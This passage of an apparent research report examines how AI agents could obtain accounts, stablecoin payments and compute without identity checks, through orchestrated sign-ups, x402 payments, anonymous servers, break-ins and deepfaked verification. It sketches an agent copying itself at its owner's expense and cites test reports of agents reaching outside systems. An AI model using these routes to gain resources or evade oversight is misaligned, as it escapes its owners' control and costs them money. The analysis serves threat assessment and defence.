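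Stripe's documentation also gives a command that changes the limit without any prompts, and it mentions no further approval by the account holder. Unless Stripe requires confirmation elsewhere, an agent that can run this command could raise its own limit.

### How strong is the first check?

Stripe's attestation could mean that a business has passed a KYC check, or only that someone has logged in with an email address and added a card. Stripe's *Set up your account* suggests that Stripe has both kinds of customer. A new account works in a test environment immediately, but its holder must verify a business before using Stripe's services live. That verification is designed for businesses that take payments, while a developer whose agent rents servers only makes payments.

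None of the four human steps that InfoQ lists is a check of legal identity, and Cloudflare uses the email address to decide whether the customer is new. Cloudflare therefore probably learns only that someone controls a Stripe login and can pay. If so, any KYC check happened at the bank that issued the card.

Cloud companies don't usually ask for identity documents, so a login that Stripe vouches for mostly replaces a form and perhaps a phone code, which agents were already learning to handle. The scheme would weaken identity checks much more if a bank opened accounts based on the same login, but Stripe's catalogue lists no banks.

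Other platforms may be weaker entry points than Stripe. Any platform with signed-in users can fill Stripe's role, which Cloudflare calls the "Orchestrator". The platform vouches for its user in one request, and Cloudflare creates the account. Cloudflare suggests that a company selling a coding agent might do this. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that Stripe has added a similar feature, which lets other platforms create credentials and set up services for their developers.

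Before such schemes, a platform with careless sign-up checks gave poorly vetted users access only to its own services. As an Orchestrator, it can also open accounts for them at every provider that trusts it. An agent can seek out the most lenient platform, just as it can choose among banks. Cloudflare's announcement sets no minimum standard for checking users, but Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, so it could turn some away.

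Sign-up fraud suggests that a signed-in account proves little. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, has said that about one in six new accounts on popular AI platforms is fake, according to *Oszuści wzięli na celownik AI. Kradną tokeny. Eksperci alarmują „to już plaga*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's summary of a *Fortune* report. Criminal groups open thousands of accounts to collect free computing allowances, which they use or resell. In one month, Stripe's fraud software blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups at eight AI companies. One was Lovable, whose users build software by instructing an AI, so it resembles the platforms that Cloudflare hopes will act as Orchestrators.

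These figures come from a company that sells fraud detection, and they describe organised fraud by people, so they don't show that agents are opening the accounts. But if false sign-ups are this common on AI platforms, Cloudflare can't infer much about a user's legal identity from their being signed in to one. The payment method is better evidence. A fake account with no card can still get whatever a provider gives away free, but not the $100 a month.

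### Accounts with nobody behind them

Agents can open some accounts without a principal. In June 2026, Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) announced that agents could put small programs online without sign-up or login. Cloudflare says it deletes a temporary account after 60 minutes unless somebody claims it. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2026) had GPT-5.5 build a small web tool and deploy it this way, and the feature worked as advertised. He added that people could also use the feature because it doesn't depend on AI.

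This disproves the claim that every chain starts from a verified principal, but the exception is small. To keep a program online for 30 days, an agent would have to deploy it 720 times, and Cloudflare could notice the pattern. Temporary accounts also don't provide money or a machine that could run a large model.

Less than two months later, Cloudflare introduced an identity and wallet service that ties agents more closely to their owners. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the service gives an agent "a link to the human or organization" that owns it, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026). Merchants will be able to confirm that an agent is acting for a customer, according to *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026). The account holder can give each agent its own sub-wallet, with an allowance,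 a list of permitted sellers and a maximum transaction size. The wallets will hold stablecoins, digital tokens with a fixed value, which agents can also spend over the x402 protocol ("Money and compute obtained without an identity check"). Customers can choose whether to share the wallet name that identifies them to merchants.

### How widely agents use these schemes

Stripe has published the most informative usage figures. Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool and account for nearly 40% of the traffic to its documentation. Stripe Projects, the product behind the Cloudflare scheme, had 49 providers at the time and has added more since. None of these figures shows how many accounts agents opened or how much money they spent, and most of the agents presumably belong to developers who had logged in themselves.

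When InfoQ reported on the launch, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest sellers of computing power, still required a person to create a cloud account. To get a great deal of computing power, an agent would probably have had to use one of them or many smaller providers at once.

So far, reports of harm from the new schemes mostly describe errors or predict problems. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the user asks for the domain superseal.club and the agent gets superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer also quoted there, described a hypothetical agent that keeps retrying a failed request and runs up $400 overnight on a $5 task. Another commenter sarcastically suggested that agents would make fraud easier by removing the need to register domains by hand. None of these examples involves an unsponsored agent getting an account through the schemes.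 The absence of such reports isn't strong evidence that it hasn't happened, because a provider that sees a valid login and a working card has little reason to investigate.

The payment protocols also have flaws that don't depend on false identities. AAIF cites July 2026 research that found 33 vulnerabilities across three agent-commerce platforms. The attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process, regardless of which model ran the agent. A thorough identity check on the customer doesn't help if a merchant or processor later fails to verify a permission properly.

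### Sponsored and unsponsored agents

For a sponsored agent acting within its instructions, the preserving reading is more accurate. The agent could already have used its owner's accounts, so the new schemes save time but don't give it anything its owner couldn't have got. They may also make the owner easier to find. Under AP2, for instance, the merchant and the payment companies can keep signed mandates and receipts as evidence for a dispute, and a developer's card backs purchases made through Stripe. How much the record reveals about the owner depends on the check the bank or platform ran at the start.

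To pay by card, an unsponsored agent must borrow a card, steal one, take over an account that has one attached, or open an account under a false name. The Visa and Mastercard schemes add another obstacle if the agent runs on software that neither company has approved. But an agent that takes over a customer's login on an approved platform may look normal to a merchant, because the platform's signature is genuine and the payment token is valid. The approval would then help the agent get past defences that would have blocked an unknown bot. An AP2 mandate signed with a key that only the user holds would protect better against this than one that the merchant accepts because it trusts the agent's provider.

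One successful deception can now be worth more when the same login opens accounts at several providers. At the previous section's invented cost of $4 per attempt, an agent with a stolen card that could obtain $100 of services from one provider would break even if 4% of its attempts succeeded. If one login opened accounts at eight providers, each with its own $100 limit, the agent could obtain $800 of services and break even at 0.5%. In this respect the eroding reading is right, even if no individual check gets weaker.

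If all eight accounts depend on one card and one Stripe login, the bank or Stripe could also cut off payment for all of them with a single decision. Stripe can compare sign-ups across many companies, which no single provider can do.

Cutting off payment may not close the accounts, though. Stripe places them in the customer's own name so that customers can keep their services and manage them directly. Customers have good reason to want this. One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained about an earlier arrangement in which the hosting company Fly.io opened accounts with another firm that customers could reach only through Fly.io. But an independent account may stay open after the login that created it is shut off, at least on a free plan, until the provider learns of the problem and acts. How well one check at the start protects everyone therefore depends on whether the companies involved share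 news of fraud as readily as they shared the original approval.

### Agents that exceed their mandate

Neither reading deals well with an agent that has a real principal but goes beyond what the principal wanted. The identity check has succeeded, the login is genuine and the card belongs to the right person. The principal's protection depends on how narrow the permission is and who enforces it.

ACP's payment token is the strictest of these designs. It works once, at one merchant, up to a fixed amount, so the agent can't use it to buy a server or a phone number elsewhere. AP2's open mandates are looser, because the user approves limits before knowing exactly what the agent will buy. The merchant and credential provider check the purchase against those limits, so the agent can't simply ignore them. But the shopping agent drafts the mandate that the user signs, so it could give itself more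 freedom by proposing generous limits, which the user might approve without reading closely.

AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting further open mandates until it has received a rejection for the last one, so that it can't use one permission to approve several purchases. This rule applies to the shopping agent, the only participant that the rest of the design assumes might misbehave. Merchants and payment companies need their own records of used mandates to catch an agent that breaks it.

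American Express has instead committed to covering eligible cardholders for losses caused by a registered agent's errors, according to Mastercard's guide. This shifts the cost to a company that can afford to investigate, but it doesn't prevent the agent from acquiring anything.

Stripe Projects restricts agents less than the other schemes do. Its default settings limit how much an agent spends with each provider, but not what it buys. An agent that a developer asks to build a website can therefore also get an email address, a phone service, access to a language model and a sandbox from the same catalogue. The lightweight agents described in *Personality self-replicators* need little more. Such an agent could set up a copy of itself at the developer's expense, without forging a document or stealing a card.

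The copy would be unsponsored, since nobody knowingly lent it the account, but every provider would see a customer in good standing. It would keep running on the owner's money until someone noticed the charges or it found another source. An owner who checked Stripe's report of spending by provider would see any unfamiliar paid phone or model account, but not free accounts, which produce no charges. A provider stays linked to the owner's Stripe account until the owner removes it.

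## Money and compute obtained without an identity check

An agent that wanted to stop relying on its owner's accounts could keep its money in a self-held wallet and buy from services that accept payment from such wallets without asking for a name. Whether it could get everything it needs this way depends on what those services sell, how much they sell, and how the agent would get money into its wallet.

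### Self-held wallets

To create a self-held wallet, a program picks a very large random number, the private key, and calculates an address from it. Anyone can send tokens to the address. To spend them, the program signs an instruction with the private key. The computers that run the blockchain (the shared ledger of which address holds what) accept any instruction if the signature is valid and the address holds enough to cover the payment. The ledger contains addresses and amounts but no names, and nothing in it distinguishes a person from a program.

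In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects financial agents to appear first on blockchains, where programs can already trade and lend without the kind of account that regulated finance requires. In regulated finance, an agent would have to go through account opening, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a decision about who is liable for it. Gong adds that easier access doesn't make blockchain markets safer.

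A new wallet is empty, though, and most people fill theirs by buying tokens from an exchange, which checks their identity. An unsponsored agent would need tokens from someone who already has some, such as a client who pays it, a donor or a victim of theft. An exchange may have checked the identity of whoever first bought those tokens with dollars, but not the agent's. The wallet removes the need for a bank account but doesn't make it easier to earn money, which was probably already the bigger obstacle.

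### One x402 payment

Fees make cards a poor way to pay a few cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments, 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a two-cent purchase, the 30-cent charge alone would be 15 times the price. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402, a protocol for payments this small. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s and left unused.

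Suppose an agent wants a language model to answer a question, and a seller charges two cents. According to Coinbase, the purchase goes as follows. The agent sends its question to the seller's server, which replies with the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer two cents' worth of a stablecoin to that address, and sends the question again with the authorisation attached. The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, which confirms that it is valid. The server then runs the model, asks the facilitator to carry out the transfer, and sends the answer once the transfer goes through.

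The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the payer only signs, so an agent doesn't need a second token to cover fees. The signature fixes the recipient and the amount, which prevents the facilitator from diverting the money.

Polygon, a blockchain network that runs its own facilitators, says the exchange needs "no signup, API key, or contract". The seller learns only the buyer's wallet address. Coinbase does screen addresses and declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk ones. But this only checks where the money has been, so a new wallet that received its tokens from an ordinary client would probably pass. Sellers can also use a facilitator other than Coinbase, or verify and settle payments themselves.

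### How much of the traffic is real

By September 2026, agents had supposedly made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) takes the figure from a report by Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. With other blockchains included, the total is over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, and 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less.

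The number of payments is easy to inflate. Because the facilitator pays the fees, somebody who controls two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth at almost no cost, and rewards tied to activity may give them a reason to. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments on Base to find out how many were like this. They checked whether money reached anybody outside the payer's control, since automation alone wouldn't distinguish these payments from those of real agents. They also grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses.

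Ling and colleagues found that 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Three wallets made nearly all of the payments to themselves, about 27 million, and all three stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. A further 63.8% of payments stayed within a linked group that wasn't completely closed. One operator, lnpay, ran 337 wallets that sent 31.6 million payments to its own address, and 98% of that money returned to the wallet that had funded them. Ling and colleagues don't call these payments fictitious, because a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern, but the payments aren't evidence of independent buyers either. Only 15% of payments reached someone outside the payer's group.

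*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain-data company TRM Labs, uses simpler filters. It removes self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then estimates how much of the remainder came from agents. A permissive test counts any payer whose payments were small and varied in price. A strict test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a third estimate, which Visa funded and made with the data company Artemis. It excludes identified wash trading (sham payments meant to inflate activity) and test payments.

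| Source | What it covers | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which about $0.15 million to $1.9 million looks like agents |
| Visa | x402 since its launch, to 21 April 2026 | Higher than $15 million | $15.0 million |

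The range in the top row is wide because its ends measure different things. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a seller listed in Coinbase's public catalogue from outside that seller's own group. The upper figure counts everything that isn't provably fictitious, including lnpay's traffic. Hodge acknowledges that his estimate counts an agent as a script if it keeps buying one service at one price.

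Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* cites Artemis data showing that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. That could be because sham traffic left. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?*, also using Artemis data, reports that the artificial share of transactions dropped from around 90% to between 20% and 30%. The study of linked wallets gives little reason to think the market is that clean, and Artemis's filter may count payments as genuine that Ling and colleagues would trace to a single group.

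Still, all the estimates are small. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 buyers on Base who spent $639,049 in 30 days last summer, or about $38 each, and their method doesn't remove wash trading. Some buyers spend much more. According to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, about 4,000 wallets account for 90% of the adjusted total, or roughly $4,300 per wallet since the launch. Some of those wallets may belong to companies running ordinary scripts.

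### What an agent could buy

Model access is the largest category of x402 purchases in the Chainalysis figures, ahead of data and search. FintecDaily gives two cents as a typical price for a question and eight cents for a piece of code. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, lists web scraping (at a cent per query), browser sessions and image generation. Dune, which sells blockchain data, lets buyers without an account pay per query over a rival protocol from Stripe and the payments company Tempo.

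This covers most of what the lightweight agents in *Personality self-replicators* need. At two cents a question, the $730 a month from the earlier example would buy 36,500 questions, or 50 an hour. Whether that is enough depends on the work, because an agent partway through a long task sends far more text with each question and pays more for it.

Much of the advertised supply doesn't exist. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but these shared only 811 distinct recipient addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 servers behind the listings, 474 replied with a request for payment. However, an agent needs only one reliable seller of model access, so dead listings delay it more than they block it.

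An agent that runs its own program continuously also needs a server, though a small one is enough if the model runs elsewhere. For years, some small hosting companies have rented servers for cryptocurrency and asked for little more than an email address. On Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, machine owners bid for a customer's job, and the customer pays from a wallet they control themselves. Most of these sales happen outside x402, so the estimates above exclude them, and nobody appears to have published a full count.

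Running a large model is much more expensive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves a little working memory. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per processor, the server costs $17,520 a month, or 24 times the budget of the lightweight agent. An agent that could buy access to a hosted model would have reason to pay this only if it wanted to run stolen weights, or to avoid the hosting company's monitoring and the model's refusals.

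The total spending that Jin and colleagues observed over 30 days would have rented 36 of these servers. Hodge puts agents' own spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is too little to rent one. It would support between 7 and 15 lightweight agents at a dollar an hour, or about 160 if his permissive test is right. These comparisons show how little agents buy now. They don't establish a limit on supply, because sellers might offer much more if buyers with money appeared. A marketplace that rents individual GPUs for cryptocurrency could plausibly supply one eight-processor server to an anonymous customer.

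Clusters for training would be harder to rent anonymously. A thousand processors at the same assumed price would cost $2.2 million a month, and they have to sit in one place with fast connections between them. Companies that own such clusters usually rent them out under negotiated contracts, often for months at a time, and want to know who will pay if the customer stops. An anonymous buyer could offer the whole sum in advance, but unlike a two-cent question, a request of that size would draw the seller's attention.

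Identity checks are therefore not a bottleneck for a lightweight agent with a source of stablecoins. They may not be a bottleneck for an agent that runs a trillion-parameter model either, although it has fewer sellers to choose from and must pay much more. They are probably still a bottleneck for an agent that needs a training cluster.

### Where identity comes back

An agent that uses only cryptocurrency avoids KYC only as long as everyone it pays accepts tokens. To pay a seller who wants dollars, it has to convert its tokens, and most exchanges require the same identity checks as a bank. It could pay someone else to convert them, which is discussed under "Companies and hired people as sources of legal identity".

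An agent's tokens can also become unusable. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid over x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. USDC's software lets Circle block an address from sending or receiving the token, even if Circle doesn't know who holds the key. An agent could exchange its USDC for a token with no issuer, such as bitcoin, before being blocked, but it would need USDC again to pay nearly any x402 seller.

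Somebody has to notice an address before it can be blocked, and agents' payments are hard to notice. Hodge points out that they are too small for nearly every threshold on value and too numerous for nearly every threshold on number, so monitoring designed for people's payments doesn't suit them. Owners can declare an agent's address in a public register, but most don't, and nobody verifies the declarations. If an agent spreads its money over a hundred addresses, Circle must find all hundred to cut it off. Addresses are free to create, though moving money between them leaves a public trail that links them.

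Stablecoin laws have so far strengthened these two controls, conversion and freezing, without extending identity checks to self-held wallets. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions. They must identify customers who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens with them, and must be technically able to block and freeze transfers. The Act gave regulators a year to write detailed rules. It takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after federal regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first. An agent that receives USDC from another wallet does not open an account with Circle, the issuer, so Circle's duty to identify account holders doesn't cover the agent.

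The European Union's regulation on crypto-assets, MiCA, requires stablecoin issuers and exchanges to be authorised. It has applied in full since December 2024, and the last grace period for companies already in business ended on 1 July 2026. A separate regulation makes exchanges collect the names of senders and recipients. If a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and their own self-held wallet, the exchange must verify that the wallet belongs to them. From July 2027, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will also ban exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts. These rules do not cover payments from one self-held wallet to another, because no regulated company handles them.

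An x402 payment usually involves a company, the facilitator, which could in principle collect names. It is unclear whether the law will require this. According to Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm cited by Coin Insider, neither MiCA nor the GENIUS Act directly addresses payments that machines make on their own. Requiring facilitators to collect names would have some effect, since one of them handled 63.5% of the payments that Ling and colleagues studied on the Base blockchain. But they identified 30 facilitators on Base alone, and a seller who wanted anonymous customers could take payments without a facilitator.

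Sellers can also require a login in addition to payment, refuse certain uses, or ban an address, although a ban achieves little if the agent can create another address. Access to models depends more on the terms of the company that built them. A reseller that takes stablecoins from anyone may itself buy from OpenAI or Anthropic through an ordinary account, which the model company can close if the reseller's customers cause trouble. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most capable models through its API. Developers of models with downloadable weights can't control access in this way, and any hosting company can offer those models. An agent without an identity may therefore end up with a somewhat weaker model more often than with none.

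### Customer checks by cloud companies

A requirement that sellers of computing power verify their customers' identities would affect agents more directly than any rule on stablecoins, because it would apply however the customer paid. The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The companies would have had to ask all customers who they were to know which ones were foreign.

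The department did not finish the rule before the administration changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order that the revocation left in place, so the department could in principle still finish that part of the rule. No final rule appears to have followed, and American cloud companies remain free to decide how much identity information to ask for.

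If the proposal had become law, it would have made only some of the routes described here harder to use. An agent renting a server from an American company would have needed a convincing identity, or at least a convincing claim to be an American customer. The proposal covered companies that sell raw computing power, storage and networks, so a company that sold only answers from a model for two cents each might have fallen outside it. Foreign sellers would have been affected only if they resold American services. It is also unclear who would have checked identities on a marketplace like Akash, where thousands of private owners could offer machines.

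### Other people's computers

An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't apply for an account, so there is no identity check to pass. Criminals have long installed software on hacked servers to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models on other customers' accounts, a practice it named "LLMjacking". The thieves didn't have to show who they were because the accounts already had verified owners.

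In July and August 2026, OpenAI, METR and Anthropic published reports of agents that had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. These cases are important evidence of what agents can do, but little evidence of how well identity checks work at banks or elsewhere. The agents weren't trying to become customers of the organisations, so even a perfect KYC system would have made no difference. Ordinary security would have helped: sealed test environments, software without known holes, well-protected passwords, and someone watching for unusual activity.

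These test results do count against any forecast that treats identity as the only obstacle to acquiring resources, since a break-in is another route to computing power. How much computing power an agent gets this way depends on how long it can stay in the system. The agents in these tests were running on computing power supplied by their developers, so entering another system for a while didn't show that they could keep running there. A small program on a neglected server might go unnoticed for months, but a trillion-parameter model needs something like the eight-processor server above, and an owner who pays $17,520 a month for one is likely to notice when it slows down. Stolen access to a hosted model is easier to hide, at least until the bill arrives, because the agent's requests are mixed in with the owner's.

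## Forged documents and deepfakes in remote verification

An agent that can't make do with stablecoins or a hacked server has to pass a bank's identity check or use an account that someone else opened. In the latest published test of agents against such a check, from spring 2025, the agents drew crude identity cards and scored zero. Also that spring, Hong Kong police announced that fraudsters using AI-altered images had opened 30 accounts at real banks. How far the Hong Kong case applies to agents depends on how often forgeries pass in general and on what the fraudsters had besides the images.

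### In front of the camera and behind it

A fraudster can deceive a remote check either in front of the camera or between the camera and the company that verifies the picture. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a forged card, or a mask or screen in place of a live face. In an injection attack, the fraudster sends the company false image data in place of the camera's. Either attack can use a deepfake, a realistic image or video of a person made or altered with AI.

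The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, lists two attacks as separate threats in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024): showing the camera a printed or on-screen image, and injecting image data without using the camera. Software that looks for the edge of a printed photograph or the glare of a screen may miss the second attack, because it involves no paper or screen.

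An agent on a rented server has no camera and no physical document or face to show one. Unless a person helps, it can submit only image data, so its chances of passing depend mainly on how well verifiers detect injected images. Most of the careful measurements, however, are of presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to a real camera.

### How often fraudsters try

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts under identities probably made with AI and used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. FinCEN has nothing to sell and receives reports from the whole American financial sector, so its alert is good evidence that some forgeries pass identity checks. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraudsters abusing the quick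 sign-up at online-only banks. Neither source estimates how often such attempts succeed.

Most published numbers come from companies that sell verification and benefit if customers worry about fraud. One of them, Veriff, flagged 4.18% of its checks in 2025 as fraudulent, according to BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent*. In the EU and UK, the share rose from 4.29% in 2024 to 9.77% in 2025. Entrust, another vendor, estimates that deepfakes make up a fifth of attempts to defeat face checks and similar tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud*.

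Vendors disagree widely about how fast injection attacks are growing. Entrust reports a rise of 40%. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) cites Jumio for a rise of 88% in 2025 and iProov for a rise of 783% in 2024. Each company sees only its own customers and presumably defines an attack differently, so these figures can't be combined into one trend.

They also include only the attempts a company caught. In this invented example, a bank receives 1,000 forged applications in one year, and the next year could go one of two ways.

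| | Forged applications | Caught | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Second year, if attempts rise and checks improve | 4,000 | 3,920 | 80 | 2% |
| Second year, if only the forgeries improve | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |

If attempts rise and checks improve, the bank can truthfully report a 313% rise in detected forgeries even though each forgery is now less likely to pass. If the forgeries improve and nothing else changes, detected forgeries fall by 16% while the pass rate quadruples. A company knows immediately how many forgeries it has caught, but it learns about the ones it missed only if somebody discovers them later.

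The number of attempts also matters. If attempts rise enough, fraudsters can end up with more accounts even when checks improve, for example 80 instead of 50.

Resubmission also inflates the count of attempts. The *Identity Fraud Report 2026* from Shufti, another vendor, describes fraudsters resubmitting a rejected document from a different device or internet address. One forged card rejected ten times can therefore count as ten attempts.

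### Pass rates in the laboratory

The best independent figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. DHS doesn't sell verification software, and it set its pass marks in advance.

Five of seven document-checking systems tested by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) accepted more forgeries than its minimum standard allowed, according to *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. DHS tested the systems on genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent ones from a laboratory run by its own investigators. One system rejected only 0.6% of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted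 over 10% of the fraudulent ones. The article does not give the number of documents tested.

Matching a selfie to the photograph on a document is much easier. DHS tested 16 matching systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of DHS's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals.

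Liveness checks fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems, of which 12 were passive, meaning that they judge the picture without asking the user to do anything. Only one passive system met DHS's limit on accepted attacks, accepting 1.7% of them. Paravision has identified itself as the maker. Three of the six active systems met the limit, and one of those accepted no attacks. DHS didn't name the companies, so the only names known publicly are those of companies that chose to share their results.

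These liveness results are for presentation attacks. In a small university experiment on injection attacks, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026, *Not All Challenges Are Equal*) recorded six volunteers in 108 live sessions, 36 genuine and 72 with a false face injected into the video. Their system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With counts this small, one more accepted attack would have raised the first rate to 4.2%. The researchers tested their own system and left out sessions in which somebody ran out of time, so either rate might be different in practice.

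Firc and colleagues also found that asking people to move in unpredictable ways makes a false face easier to detect. Given one random attack and one genuine session, their detector rated the attack as more suspicious 87.8% of the time when people sat still and 98.8% when they followed a series of instructions. But not every instruction helped, and one type made detection worse against one of the two attack tools. The instructions may therefore need to change as new attack tools appear.

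Tools for faking video in remote identity checks are cheap. The World Economic Forum examined 17 programs for replacing faces and eight for injecting video, all discussed online between July 2024 and April 2025. Three of the eight injection programs were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. The most expensive would add about $4 per attempt if used for 750 attempts. But only five of the 17 face programs worked in real time, according to their own documentation, and most of the injection programs seemed unable to defeat modern checks reliably. In January 2026 the World Economic Forum said this barrier "may soon diminish" and predicted that five trends would raise the risk over the next 12 to 15 months, a period ending around April 2027.

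### Pass rates at real banks

Counts of forged applications that real firms approved are rarer, but police in Hong Kong have published one from a case in 2022 and 2023. Lenders approved one of 20 loan applications with AI-generated images, for HK$70,000, according to The Star's *HK cops encounter fraud syndicate that used AI generated images* (2023).

Fraudsters succeeded much more often in the later cases. The South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) describes a case that police announced in April 2025. The group used at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost, and banks approved 30 of its 44 applications (68%), according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reports that another group, active from September 2024 to April 2025, succeeded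 with 19 of 23 applications (83%).

The figures of 5%, 68% and 83% don't show a trend, because they come from three groups that police caught applying to different firms for different products. The police have no software to sell, but they announce the cases they have solved, and groups that failed at every bank were less likely to be investigated. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2026, says the police keep no breakdown of how fraudsters misuse identities, so there is no citywide figure.

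Still, 68% is far above what DHS or Firc and colleagues found for the better systems. Selection explains part of the difference, and the lost cards probably explain much of the rest. The cards had real people's genuine numbers, so checking them against ordinary records would have revealed nothing wrong. The fraudsters had changed the photographs, and the banks had no official photograph to compare them with. Francis Fong, a technology-industry representative, told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify the faces of all Hongkongers. Even perfect matching software would have approved a selfie that matched the false photograph on the card.

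### Defences and their cost to honest customers

A certificate for a liveness test usually refers to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting on presentation attacks. Laboratories that follow it report the share of attacks that a system accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. Firc and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't cover injection. A certified system may therefore never have been tested against injection, the kind of attack that an agent would use.

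European standards bodies have started to fill this gap. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), CEN/TS 18099 sets out how to test for injection attacks, including tests with genuine users. ETSI TS 119 461, a standard for companies that issue electronic signatures and similar services, now requires independent testing of that kind. The ETSI standard doesn't by itself oblige every bank to buy a tested system.

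Where a company sets its threshold largely determines whether it rejects fewer forgeries or fewer honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. Applying the measured error rates to these invented numbers gives the following results.

| System | Fraudsters accepted, of 1,000 | Honest customers rejected, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Document check with the fewest false rejections (DHS) | 138 | 594 |
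| Paravision's passive liveness check (DHS) | 17 | Fewer than 495 |
| Idemia's active liveness check (DHS) | 33 | 4,752 |
| Firc and colleagues' injection check | 28 | About 11,000 |

The systems faced different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows that even a small false-alarm rate can affect many honest people. Idemia's system would reject about five honest customers for every fraudster it stopped. It also took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's. Most rejected customers can presumably try again or ask for a human reviewer, though some will give up. False alarms also make Veriff's figures harder to interpret. A check that wrongly flagged 4.8% of honest users would produce a higher "fraud" rate than Veriff's worldwide 4.18% even if no fraudster had applied.

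With device attestation, the phone's hardware or operating system signs a statement that the device is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the bank's app, so the check doesn't depend on judging the picture. The World Economic Forum found that injection tools sometimes got past checks on web pages, but generally failed against apps that tested the phone's integrity and gave the user unpredictable instructions. These checks disadvantage customers who have an old or modified phone, or who want to apply from a computer. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* proposes using the phone's motion sensors too, since a person taking a selfie moves the phone slightly. Customers would have nothing extra to do, but they would share more data. The paper tested stand-ins for attacks, which it acknowledges falls short of a full injection test.

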